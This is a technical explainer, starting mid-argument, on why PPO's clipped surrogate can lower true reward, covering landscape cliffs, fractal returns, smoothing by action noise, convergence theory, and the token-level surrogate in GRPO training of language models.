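We can also see this by integrating F around a closed loop. If F were the gradient of some function, the integral would be zero. Suppose we raise p₁ from 0.1 to 0.9, then raise p₂ by the same amount, then lower p₁ and finally p₂ to their starting values. The four steps contribute 0.08γ, 0.72, −0.72γ and −0.08, which add up to 0.64(1 − γ), or 0.0064 at γ = 0.99. Since the total is not zero, F is not the gradient of any function.

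In another example constructed by Nota and Thomas, exact updates drive the policy towards the lowest possible return, with or without discounting. One parameter controls the action in every state. The first action gives a reward of +1 in the first state and −2 in the second, then leads to +100. The second action gives −1 and then +2, and leads to −100. With γ = 0, the update uses only immediate rewards and gives both decisions equal weight. The difference of 4 in the second state therefore outweighs the difference of 2 in the first, and the policy moves towards always choosing the second action. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that similar examples are possible with γ = 0.99 in long tasks.

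For a fixed batch, PPO's surrogate is still an ordinary function with a gradient, and Nota and Thomas added a statement to this effect in October 2026. Their theorem concerns successive updates, as new policies collect new data. Even with unlimited samples and tiny steps, there may be no single quantity that every update increases. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the total reward. This description is more useful for the landscapes because they plot total reward. Running the same large-batch comparison at several discount factors would measure the bias.

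### Which causes can survive a million pairs?

Su and colleagues bound how far PPO can remain from a point where the true gradient is zero, with separate terms for reusing a finite batch, for the policy drifting away from its data, and for clipping. Only the term for batch reuse shrinks as the batch grows. The other two are proportional to the KL divergence that the update allows, so shorter steps reduce them. These terms are upper limits under strong assumptions that rule out ordinary neural-network PPO, and they don't show which effect is largest in practice.

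TRPO's steps from a million pairs mostly agreed with the reward. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that PPO-M's large-batch steps lowered the reward just as standard PPO's did, even though PPO-M does not scale rewards.

| Cause | With a million pairs | Present in TRPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the batch's noise | much weaker | less so: one step per batch |
| Biased advantages | may remain | yes |
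| Discounting | remains | yes |
| Reward scaling | remains | no, but PPO-M lacks it too |
| Long steps that clipping fails to stop | remain | no: a KL limit applies |

Discounting and biased advantages are therefore unlikely to explain PPO's failure on their own, unless they were worse for the PPO agents. Reward scaling cannot be a necessary cause, and reward clipping probably isn't one either, since the 2020 description of PPO-M also omits it. That makes overlong steps the leading explanation.

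The KL measurements seem to be evidence against this, but they come from ordinary updates, and a PPO update computed from a million pairs may be much longer. PPO's optimiser, Adam, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step when successive gradients agree, and by less when they conflict. At the study's learning rate for Humanoid, 0.00025, 320 Adam steps with gradients in complete agreement would move 29,000 parameters a total distance of about 14, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary updates. Cleaner gradients conflict less, so the same settings could move the policy many times further. This would also fit the team's remark that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates.

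Two further measurements could show why the reward falls. The first is to shorten PPO's million-pair step until its average KL divergence equals TRPO's limit, then measure the reward. If the reward rises, the original step was too long. If it still falls, the second is to take a TRPO step using the same batch, advantages and processed rewards. If that step also lowers the reward, this would suggest that the training signal is the cause. If it raises the reward, this would suggest that the cause is the direction produced by PPO's many gradient steps.

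## Is the true reward landscape itself rough?

The true reward landscape is partly rough. Some sharp drops in reward remain no matter how many episodes one runs, and they can lie along the gradient, where a slightly too large step would reach them. But the finest roughness researchers have reported occurs mostly with deterministic policies, and PPO's random actions average much of it out.

If the true reward were rough, any surrogate, even one built from exact advantages, would match it closely only over a shorter distance. PPO's steps would then be more likely to be too long, which is the leading explanation for its failures with a million pairs.

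### Noise and roughness

The 2018 plots from 2,000 pairs look jagged because each point averages only a few episodes. Averaging four times as many episodes halves the error, so this jaggedness fades as episodes are added, while any roughness in the true reward J remains.

Making the policy and the simulator deterministic and starting every run from the same state also removes the noise entirely, so a single run gives the exact return. But this return is a different function from J, which averages over the policy's random actions. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies below comes from this difference.

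### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted the total reward around trained PPO agents in 27 environments (five classic control tasks, ten MuJoCo tasks and twelve Atari games). They first used random directions, scaled to the size of the network's weights. Easy tasks showed broad hills and plateaus, while games with rare rewards were mostly flat or spiky. Some of those spikes may be noise, because the standard error averaged 65 per cent of the reward on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents seldom score, compared with 0.8 per cent on Hopper.

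The team then estimated the policy gradient from a million time steps at checkpoints throughout training and measured the reward along it. In almost every environment they occasionally found a "cliff", where the reward holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. For a later test, they selected cliffs where the reward fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 from the current parameters. To avoid mistaking noise for a cliff, they also required the fall to be at least a quarter of the range of rewards across all checkpoints. On Hopper, a fall of half the reward is far larger than the evaluation error.

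Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that stretching a plot's axis can make any peak look like a cliff. They set every gradient to length 1 but scaled the random directions by the weights, so steepness can't be compared directly between the two. But on InvertedDoublePendulum, a balancing task, the reward fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction, and both of those used the same scale.

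An ordinary update could plausibly reach a cliff at 0.04. The Humanoid updates in the 2018 study had a length of about 0.2. If such an update has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, it moves only 0.02 along it, half the 0.04 within which Sullivan and colleagues looked for cliffs. A more accurate update of the same length would go well past 0.04. Noise may therefore help updates avoid some cliffs by sending most of the step in other directions. This comparison is rough because the networks and tasks differ.

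### Does PPO avoid the cliffs?

To check that cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues picked 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others. From each, they trained briefly with PPO or with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method that has no clipping. They measured the reward over 1,000 episodes before and after, repeated this ten times per checkpoint, and averaged the percentage changes. With 2,048 steps per update, the results were:

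| Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, other | PPO, cliff | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

A2C lost reward on the cliff checkpoints at every learning rate, and it gained reward on the other checkpoints at all but the highest rate. With 128 steps per update, it lost reward on the cliff checkpoints and gained reward on the others at all four rates. The plotted cliffs therefore predict where A2C's updates reduce reward.

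Sullivan and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that PPO avoids the cliffs, because PPO barely changed the reward in any setting. Its average change stayed between −0.4 and +0.4 per cent. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it lost 0.1 per cent on the ordinary checkpoints, where A2C gained 4.4 per cent. An algorithm that left the policy untouched would score about the same as PPO. Showing that PPO avoids cliffs while learning would require a setting in which it improves on ordinary checkpoints and still does not lose reward on the cliff checkpoints.

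The last row is also puzzling. At a learning rate of 0.5, Adam's first step would move a network with 5,000 parameters a distance of about 35, almost 900 times the distance that defined a cliff, and clipping does not limit that step. A step that large should wreck most trained policies, yet PPO's average reward hardly changed. The learning rates may not have taken effect as intended, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about how step size matters.

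Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They did not test which part of PPO was responsible, and they used some deliberately poor settings to make sure the updates reached the cliffs. How often a well-tuned agent falls off one remains unknown.

### Sharp curvature along the gradient

A cliff need not be a break in the landscape. A smooth but sharply curved function can look the same. Suppose the reward along some direction has slope g and curves downward at rate c. After a step of length x, the change in reward is about

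gx − ½cx².

The reward peaks at x = g/c and returns to its starting value at x = 2g/c. In the two-state task at p = 0.1, g is 0.6 and c is 4, so the peak is 0.15 away, at p = 0.25, and the gain is gone at p = 0.4. If the curvature were ten times greater and the slope were the same, the peak would be only 0.015 away.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* gives a reason the gradient might often point in such directions. For twelve simulated tasks, the researchers used a million state-action pairs to compute the 100 directions in which PPO's policy objective curves most. In a typical policy network with 5,000 parameters, a random gradient would have about 2 per cent of its squared length in these directions, but the actual gradients had a much larger share. The researchers suggest that this explains why the cliffs appear along the gradient and not along random directions.

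They did not measure the reward's curvature, but assumed that a sharply curved objective goes with a sharply curved reward. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because at the old policy the surrogate matches the reward's slope but not its curvature. In the two-state task, the unclipped surrogate doesn't curve at all. A direct test would measure the reward the same short distance to either side of the current policy, along each of the most curved directions.

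The same study found that gradients computed from many samples tend to lie more in the sharply curved directions than minibatch gradients do, because noise moves a gradient away from those directions. If the reward also curves sharply there, a less noisy PPO step of the same length would overshoot sooner. This could have contributed to the failure in 2018 of the PPO steps computed from a million pairs, although the difference between the two kinds of gradient was usually small.

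More data would not remove this difficulty. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argues that policy optimisation would be hard even with a perfect gradient, because of the shape of the objective, and that this shape depends heavily on the task.

### When the reward has no gradient

The reward must have a slope to have curvature. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) argue that it has none in some control tasks. Their argument starts from chaotic systems, where two runs that start a tiny distance δ apart separate exponentially. After t steps they are about δe^(λt) apart, where the rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent.

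Discounting works against this growth. A difference at step t counts only γᵗ as much, so its contribution to the discounted return is roughly δ(γe^λ)ᵗ. There are two cases:

1. If λ is below −log γ, the contributions shrink from step to step. Their sum is proportional to δ, so a small change has a small effect.
2. If λ is above −log γ, the contributions grow until the runs are as far apart as the system allows, after about log(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on only discounting matters, and the total difference is proportional to δ^α, with α = −log γ / λ.

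In the second case α is below 1. As δ shrinks, the difference in return shrinks more slowly than δ, so the ratio between them grows without limit and no slope exists. At γ = 0.99, −log γ is about 0.01, so a separation rate of just over 1 per cent per step is enough to bring α below 1. At γ = 0.9, the rate would need to be about 10.5 per cent.

A simple example in the paper reaches this limit. The state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by a constant and caps the result at ±1, and the cost of a step is the size of the state. With a multiplier of 1.02 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.51. The total discounted cost is 0 when the state starts at 0, because it stays there. From 0.0001 the total is about 1.9, because the state reaches 1 after about 465 steps. Starting a hundred times closer to 0 reduces the total only about tenfold, to 0.18. Wang, Herbert and Gao extend the argument from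 starting states to policy parameters with the performance difference identity, the formula behind the surrogate.

Their theorem limits how rough the reward can be, but it does not prove that the reward is that rough in any particular task. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant reward is perfectly smooth however chaotic the motion, and that the objective is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable and the task has a fixed, finite length. The simulated robots run for at most about 1,000 steps, so their landscapes need not be fractal. In practice this may make little difference. At λ = 0.02, a disturbance would grow by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, over 1,000 steps if nothing limited it. A slope that steep exists but is useless to an optimiser. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that ending an episode when the robot falls also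 breaks the smoothness, since a tiny change can decide whether the run continues.

The team perturbed random policies and measured how the variance of their returns grew with the size of the perturbation. On a log-log plot, a smooth objective gives a slope of about 2. A non-chaotic inverted pendulum gave 1.98. For Acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated α was 0.43. Hopper's return along the estimated gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ = 0.99.

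The Hopper result is weaker evidence about PPO than it seems. The team used an untrained policy with weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, while PPO implementations normally start with much smaller weights. With such large weights, a small change in the state can flip the network's output from one extreme to the other, which makes erratic motion more likely. The team also made the policy deterministic before measuring its return.

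### What random actions smooth out

Putting the randomness back smooths the landscape. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In a given state, the policy's expected future reward is a blurred version of Q, the value of each action. The blurring obeys the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material, with σ² in place of time. Sharp features of Q disappear as σ grows, just as hot spots fade over time.

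The blur multiplies the height of a ripple in Q with wavelength w by exp(−2π²σ²/w²), so fine detail shrinks most. At σ = 0.05, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 keeps less than 1 per cent of its height, while one of wavelength 0.5 keeps 82 per cent. The blurred function has a gradient even if Q has none, so a policy-gradient method can still find a direction that improves it. But this result holds for one state at a time. All states share the same network, so the directions that help in different states can cancel.

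But blurring also removes narrow peaks. Wang and colleagues trained a Hopper to stand still at four noise levels. Training was stable at σ = 0.05 and 0.5, but not at 0.005, where the blurring was too weak, or at 5, where it was too strong. In a second task, a drone with two propellers had to balance, which requires almost exactly equal thrust from both, so the best policy sits on a narrow peak. When they started training from that policy, the reward dropped after one round and never recovered.

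J includes the policy's randomness, and when the drone's thrust is noisy, J is no longer highest at the spike. The optimiser can correctly increase J and still move away from the best deterministic controller, so the drone's failure is not a surrogate gap in the sense used so far.

This helps to reconcile the fractal plots with the smooth ones from 2018. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the reward over about a million pairs per point. If they drew the actions at random, as PPO does in training, averaging blurred the fine structure that appears in deterministic returns. Their grid would also have missed features much smaller than its spacing, whereas the Acrobot plots zoom in to ten-millionths of the estimated gradient. Training may also explain part of the difference. The deterministic landscape was fractal around the untrained Hopper but smooth after 100 rounds of training with σ = 0.05, because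 the robot had learned to move stably. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) also shows smooth landscapes on a larger scale, with almost spherical peaks around policies trained with PPO and a related algorithm on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid.

A smooth landscape can still have cliffs, because it can fall steeply in one direction, as the reward did along PPO's steps in 2018. The blurring may also weaken during training, because PPO can learn to reduce its action noise. This makes the policy more precise but exposes finer detail in the landscape. It would happen late in training, when the surrogate becomes a poor approximation of the true reward, but nobody has tested whether the two are connected.

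### How much returns vary after one update

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* measures how rough the deterministic landscape is at the scale of a real update. The researchers took 600 policies, 200 each from the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3. They updated each policy in 1,000 separate ways, each with a different batch, and ran each updated policy once for up to 1,000 steps. The policies and simulator were deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so any difference in return came from the update.

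Policies with similar average returns after an update differed widely in how much those returns varied. For some policies, up to about one update in ten cut the return to less than half its most common value. Two SAC policies on Hopper had similar returns, but the one in the rougher region had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more prone to falling, while the other stayed upright.

The team compared successful and failing runs of updated TD3 policies to find out how the failures happen. In nearly every pair, both policies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In Walker2d, the robot fell and the episode ended. In HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the robot got stuck, though it sometimes recovered. The updates had made policies that were already close to failing fail suddenly, rather than making them slightly worse at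 everything.

Random actions can smooth out this roughness in J by averaging over outcomes, but the variation in outcomes can then add noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose that, without action noise, an updated policy collects 3,000 points, or 600 if it falls, and tiny changes in the parameters determine whether it falls. With noisy actions, every policy in the region might fall in about a tenth of its episodes. J is then close to 2,760 throughout the region, so the landscape there is smooth. But the falls now make returns vary between episodes of a single policy. A batch of two episodes would contain no fall 81 per cent of the time, so the update would usually have no direct evidence of the danger.

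The roughness is also limited to small scales. Along a straight line between two policies from the same training run, the return averaged over small perturbations almost never collapsed, even when the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. It often collapsed between policies from different runs. A training run therefore seems to stay on one broad hill with a rough surface.

These experiments do not show how often an update lowers the average reward, because they measure the spread of returns after an update, not the change from before it. They also do not include the surrogate. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) study a related question, whether the predictions of PPO's value network reflect this variation. They trained PPO on four simulated robots and compared the returns after single updates with the value network's predictions. The table gives the standard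 deviation of those returns for PPO and a variant, and the correlation for ordinary PPO.

| Task | Spread, PPO | Spread, variant | Correlation of predictions with returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 | 0.20 |

The variant predicts a whole distribution of future rewards instead of one number, and it lowers the advantage in states where that distribution has heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme outcomes. On Walker2D it cut the spread by 75 per cent at a similar average return, but on HalfCheetah it widened the spread by more than half. Predicting the distribution without the penalty did not reliably help either, and on Walker2D it raised the spread to 1,246. Jabs and colleagues argue that PPO's updates become erratic where the value network tracks the returns poorly, and that the correction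 helps only there, but four tasks are too few to establish this. The results show that the spread depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages as well as on the environment.

### How far one can perturb a PPO policy

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured how much random noise a trained policy's weights can tolerate. They added noise to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, and defined the neighbourhood width as the noise level at which half of the perturbed copies no longer solve the task. A copy counted as solving the task if it scored at least halfway between an untrained network and the best method.

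Evolution strategies evaluate many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that score well. Across 13 settings, mostly classic control tasks, the policies they found had a median width 3.9 times that of PPO's. This is probably because evolution strategies optimise the average reward of the perturbed networks, so a policy on a narrow peak scores badly. PPO also smooths the reward by taking random actions, but it doesn't evaluate what happens when the weights themselves change.

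The advantage was 34-fold on CartPole and 2.7-fold on MountainCar. On HalfCheetah, the task closest to those in the 2018 study, the difference was at most 1.8-fold, measured by how much the actions changed under noise. On the physics puzzles of Kinetix, the neighbourhoods found by evolution strategies and PPO were about equally wide when measured by reward. PPO also reached higher returns than evolution strategies on HalfCheetah. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that gradient steps can climb narrow peaks that evolution strategies smooth over, so a narrow neighbourhood may partly be a consequence of finding a better policy.

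Nisioti and colleagues also checked whether PPO's policies are more robust in the directions in which PPO moves, and found no difference. The median ratio between the width along PPO's own path and the width in random directions was 1.00. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sullivan and colleagues, who found cliffs along the gradient but not in random directions, because the two studies measured different paths. Nisioti and colleagues followed the total movement over a whole new task, which adds up many updates, while Sullivan and colleagues followed the gradient from a single point. The PPO agents in the Nisioti study had also trained on up to twenty tasks in succession, and every method's neighbourhood narrowed over such a run, so the widths are weaker evidence about an agent that learns a single task.

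## Why does PPO improve anyway?

PPO can improve even if nearly half of its updates lower the reward, because small average gains add up over hundreds of updates while independent errors mostly cancel. The steps must be short enough that noise does little harm, and researchers tune the learning rate until agents improve. Convergence proofs for PPO exist, but ordinary training does not meet their conditions.

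*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* found that agents kept gaining reward even though their gradient estimates had almost no correlation with the true gradient and steps that improved the surrogate often reduced the true reward. The paper ends with a call for "a deeper understanding of why current methods succeed".

### How small gains add up

Suppose every update moves the policy a distance of 1 and has cosine c with a fixed good direction. After T updates, the policy has moved cT in that direction. If the sideways parts of the updates are independent errors, they partly cancel, so the sideways distance grows only as √T. The two distances are equal near T = 1/c², which is about 400 updates when c = 0.05.

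A run of a million time steps has about 490 updates:

| Cosine of each step | Updates until progress equals sideways drift | Progress after 490 | Drift after 490 | Cosine of the whole movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 100 | 49 | 22 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | about 400 | 25 | 22 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 5 | 22 | 0.22 |

Many small batches can therefore replace one large batch, provided the gradient changes little between them. In the two-state task at p = 0.3, a batch of ten episodes gives a gradient with the wrong sign 41 per cent of the time, the right sign 56 per cent, and no gradient otherwise. If each update moves p by the same tiny amount, 100 updates leave p on the wrong side of its starting point only about 6 per cent of the time.

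The model leaves out three things. First, the direction that increases reward changes as the policy moves. This matters less than it may seem, because a step increases reward if it points partly along the current gradient, regardless of the gradient's earlier direction.

Second, noise can reduce the reward. The sideways distance grows as √T, but the loss from curvature grows with the square of that distance, so it grows in proportion to T, as the gain does. If the steps are more than twice the ideal length from the noise-scale argument, the average update lowers the reward, and more updates lower it further. Halving the cosine halves the longest useful step.

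Third, errors may be correlated. If a faulty value network pushed every update in the same wrong direction with a cosine of 0.1, the accumulated error would exceed the progress made at a cosine of 0.05, however long the run lasted. Correlation can also help, because after an overshoot the next batch comes from the new policy and its gradient points back. In the two-state task, the seventh exact update undoes most of the loss from the sixth.

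Ilyas and colleagues chose their learning rates by grid search, with 2,048 time steps per update. Learning rates that made the updates too large for the noise in the gradient estimates would have scored badly in the search. The agents in the study therefore improved partly because the search selected step sizes that suited their noisy gradients.

### Gradient ascent with a growing bias

Döring and colleagues prove convergence by treating a PPO update as one correct gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. For exact gradients, the proof goes as follows.

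1. Let L limit how quickly the true gradient can change. If the learning rate η is at most 1/L, one step changes the reward by at least ½η(|∇J|² − |b|²), where b is the error in the surrogate's gradient.
2. Each step moves the policy by at most ηG, and the error grows by at most R per unit of distance. After e steps on a batch, the error is therefore at most ηeRG.
3. The total gain cannot exceed Δ₀, the initial shortfall from the best possible reward. Adding up K steps on each of C batches gives

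smallest |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6.

The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second comes from reusing each batch and disappears when K = 1. The result guarantees that the true gradient becomes small at some point in the run, up to the second term, but not that the final policy is good. By the first part of the proof, a step can still lower the reward when the error is larger than the true gradient. This is most likely near an optimum, where the true gradient is small.

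To put numbers into the bound, we assume rewards between −1 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99, a clipping range of 0.2 and an initial shortfall of 100. We also assume that the proof's limits on the size of ∇ log π and on its rate of change are both 1. Under these assumptions, R is about 8 billion, G is 20,000 and L is 2 million, while |∇J|² can never exceed 100 million.

With 490 batches and one exact step per batch at the largest allowed learning rate, the bound is about 800,000, which is informative but weak. With the best choice of K above 1, it is about 2 billion, which is uninformative. At these settings, extra surrogate steps improve the guarantee only if the learning rate is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Döring and colleagues call the constants "huge" and offer the theorem as structural insight.

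The theorem for sampled gradients adds two terms that more updates don't reduce. One comes from noise and shrinks only as the batch size grows. The other comes from bias in the advantage estimates. In the example above, where values can reach 100, a typical bias of 3 is enough to push this second term past 100 million.

Because of its noise term, this proof guarantees a gain over one pass only if the squared error of the pass's average gradient is smaller than the squared true gradient. When the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.05, the squared error is about 400 times larger. The proof is therefore consistent with every such pass lowering the reward, although the average pass may raise it, so it does not contain the accumulation argument.

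Several assumptions also fail in ordinary training:

| Assumption | PPO on a simulated robot |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Both vary continuously |
| Limited rewards | True once the code clips them |
| Limited ∇ log π | False for a bell-curve policy, where it grows as the torque gets further from the centre |
| Limited bias in the advantages | Plausible, but nobody knows the limit |
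| Plain gradient ascent | The 2018 study used Adam |
| No gradient from any sample outside the clipping range | PPO keeps the gradient of samples that moved the wrong way |

Because of the last difference, the proof covers the clipped objective without PPO's min, the version that trained so badly. Döring and colleagues left out the min to simplify the analysis.

Su and colleagues analyse the value network's learning together with the policy's, whereas Döring and colleagues assume a limit on the value network's bias. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) proves a stronger result, convergence to a best possible policy. It rewrites the clipped surrogate as a hinge loss, a function used in classification, with the sign of an action's advantage as the label. The loss reaches zero once the probability ratio has moved by ε in the labelled direction. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*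 (2023) gives a similar guarantee for a variant of PPO, but relies on discrete actions and very wide networks.

### Improvement without an accurate surrogate

The hinge loss suggests how PPO could improve even if the surrogate estimates the reward poorly. Suppose that in every state, a new policy makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Its average advantage is then at least zero in every state, so by the performance difference identity, the reward cannot fall, no matter how large the step is.

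Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, turn this idea into a general theory. Each update maximises the average advantage minus a penalty, called the drift. The drift must never be negative, and at the old policy both its value and its gradient must be zero. PPO fits this description because its clipped surrogate equals the unclipped surrogate minus the average of

max(0, (ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))A).

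If the advantages and the maximisation are exact, then provably no update lowers the reward, and the policies converge to the best possible reward. The penalty in the TRPO bound has to be large enough to cover the surrogate's error, but the drift doesn't. This is because the policy can choose its action probabilities freely in each state, so the maximiser's average advantage is at least as large as the drift in every state. The identity then guarantees that the reward doesn't fall.

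To check this in the two-state task, we give each state its own probability of going Right, start both at 0.1, and always take the maximiser closest to the old policy. The first exact update raises the reward from 0.08 to 0.28, and the seventh raises it to 1, the maximum. The guarantee does not hold for policies that share parameters between states, as we saw in the sixth exact update with one shared probability.

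Kuba and colleagues nevertheless suggest that PPO's practical success follows directly from these theoretical properties. Their experiments do not test this, because PPO's clipping was not among the four drifts they tried. The rewards rose steadily, as the theorem predicts, but the experiments used three toy tasks, one random seed per setting and policies with separate parameters for each state.

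They also use the theory to explain why an early version of PPO, whose KL penalty changes strength between updates, worked less well than clipping. Rescaling the penalty makes it discontinuous, so it is not a valid drift, while a fixed penalty is. But in the original PPO experiments, the changing penalty did at least as well as the fixed one, with best average scores of 0.74 and 0.72 respectively, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

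Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues (2021) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning*, they trained PPO on CliffWorld, a small grid task, with exact action values, a separate parameter for each state and action, and 100 gradient steps per update. Even with its best settings, PPO settled on a suboptimal policy, while TRPO and two other methods found the optimal one. This shows that PPO can fall short of the predicted result even without noise, value errors or shared parameters. It doesn't refute the theorem, because 100 gradient steps need not reach the exact maximum.

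### Keeping the surrogate below the reward

Vaswani and colleagues propose a different kind of guarantee, called functional mirror ascent. Their surrogate is a linear approximation of the reward as a function of the policy's action probabilities (or of related quantities), minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. They prove exactly when the penalty is strong enough to keep the surrogate at or below the reward for every policy. Since the surrogate equals the reward at the old policy, any policy that raises the surrogate also raises the reward.

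This argument also holds when states share parameters. With exact advantages and a small enough learning rate, any number of gradient steps on the surrogate is safe. PPO's own surrogate doesn't have this guarantee because it can exceed the reward.

One version of their surrogate uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1, its guarantee holds if the penalty has a weight of at least 1/(1 − γ). If the policy can choose its probabilities freely, maximising this surrogate with the smallest safe penalty multiplies each action's probability by

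1 + (1 − γ)A.

At γ = 0.99, an action needs an advantage of 20, which is 20 times the largest single reward, to reach a ratio of 1.2. PPO's surrogate favors moving every sample's ratio to the edge of the clipping range, however small the advantage. In the grid tasks, the step sizes with a guarantee gave steady but slow improvement, and the best tuned step sizes were much larger.

Vaswani and colleagues tested a variant called sPPO on simulated robots. It replaces PPO's ratio with the logarithm of the clipped ratio. Averaged over 180 runs, sPPO outperformed PPO on all five tasks. Its lead was larger with wider clipping ranges and with 100 inner updates instead of 10. Without learning-rate decay and gradient clipping, sPPO did slightly worse and PPO failed completely.

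These results fit the idea that PPO's surrogate becomes unsafe when the policy moves too far. They don't test the guarantee, because sPPO drops the penalty and uses a learned value network. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) extends the analysis to inexact updates, but requires the surrogate to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out getting stuck below its maximum. The surrogate need not satisfy this condition when neural networks are used.

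### Can any account explain the reversals too?

Mirror learning can't explain the reversals, because it predicts that no update lowers the reward. Functional mirror ascent allows them, since PPO lacks a safe surrogate, but it doesn't explain why PPO usually improves. For ordinary batches, the accumulation of small average gains over many updates explains both the reversals and the improvement. On Humanoid, the plotted rewards suggest an average gain of about 0.6 points per update. Suppose single updates vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then 45 per cent of updates lower the reward, but the reward has only about a 7 per cent chance of being lower after 150 updates than before them. The standard deviation is assumed, but the example shows that frequent reversals are compatible with steady learning.

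Accumulation alone does not explain why PPO's steps from a million pairs also lowered the reward. If small-batch and large-batch updates differ mainly in noise, the small-batch updates should on average point in roughly the same direction as the large-batch update. If even a short step in that direction lowered the reward, training would have lowered it too. The agents improved, so moving in that direction probably raises the reward at first, and the large-batch step goes too far.

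The noise in an ordinary update would then limit how far the policy moves along the true gradient. By the noise-scale formula, going from 2,000 pairs to a million would raise a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient to about 0.74, so a step of the same length would move about 15 times as far in that direction. With Adam, the large-batch step may also have been longer.

This combination of accumulation and overlong steps fits both the learning curves and the landscapes, but nobody has tested it directly. It could be wrong because Adam and clipping respond nonlinearly to noise, so the average small-batch update may point in a different direction from the large-batch one. It could also be wrong if some of the large-batch plots show agents that trained differently. If the explanation is right, lowering PPO's learning rate for the million-pair updates should turn most of the reversals into gains.

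## Does the same gap appear when language models are trained?

The same gap appears when language models are trained, although nobody seems to have measured it as directly as the 2018 study did for robots. As in robot control, PPO's surrogate matches the true reward only for small changes to the policy. Language-model training adds two further problems. The software that generates the answers often assigns slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model, so even the first gradient step can be wrong. GRPO, the variant without a value network, maximizes a transformed success rate instead of the average reward.

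### How PPO and GRPO treat an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, without discounting. In mathematics training, a checker compares the result with the known solution and returns 1 or 0, so the true reward J is the share of answers that are correct. (If a learned model of human preferences supplies the score instead, the score may also be badly specified, which is a separate problem.)

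PPO's value network, typically another language model of similar size, has to judge every partial answer. GRPO saves that memory by comparing a group of answers to the same prompt, and it gives every token of answer i the same advantage:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped surrogate to every token and averages the results over the tokens of each answer, then over the group. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *SPPO* that sampling several answers per prompt, which GRPO does instead of using a value network, slows training down.

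In GRPO, then, the reward belongs to the whole answer, while the probability ratios and the clipping act on single tokens.

### A sum in place of a product

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, worked out when this mismatch is harmless. They belong to Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team. To compute the new policy's reward exactly from old answers, one multiplies each answer's reward by the product of its token ratios. Writing each token ratio as 1 + δₜ gives

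(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σδₜ + (products of two or more δ's).

The token-level surrogate keeps the sum and drops the products. As in robot control, its gradient equals the true one at the old policy and stays close while the δ's are small. How small they must be depends on the length of the answer. For 1,000 tokens that all have the same ratio:

| Ratio of each token | Exact weight of the answer | First-order weight |
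|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 20,959 | 11 |

In real answers, some ratios are above 1 and others are below, so much of this effect cancels out. But even the ratio in the last row is well within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping individual tokens does not keep the approximation accurate for a long answer.

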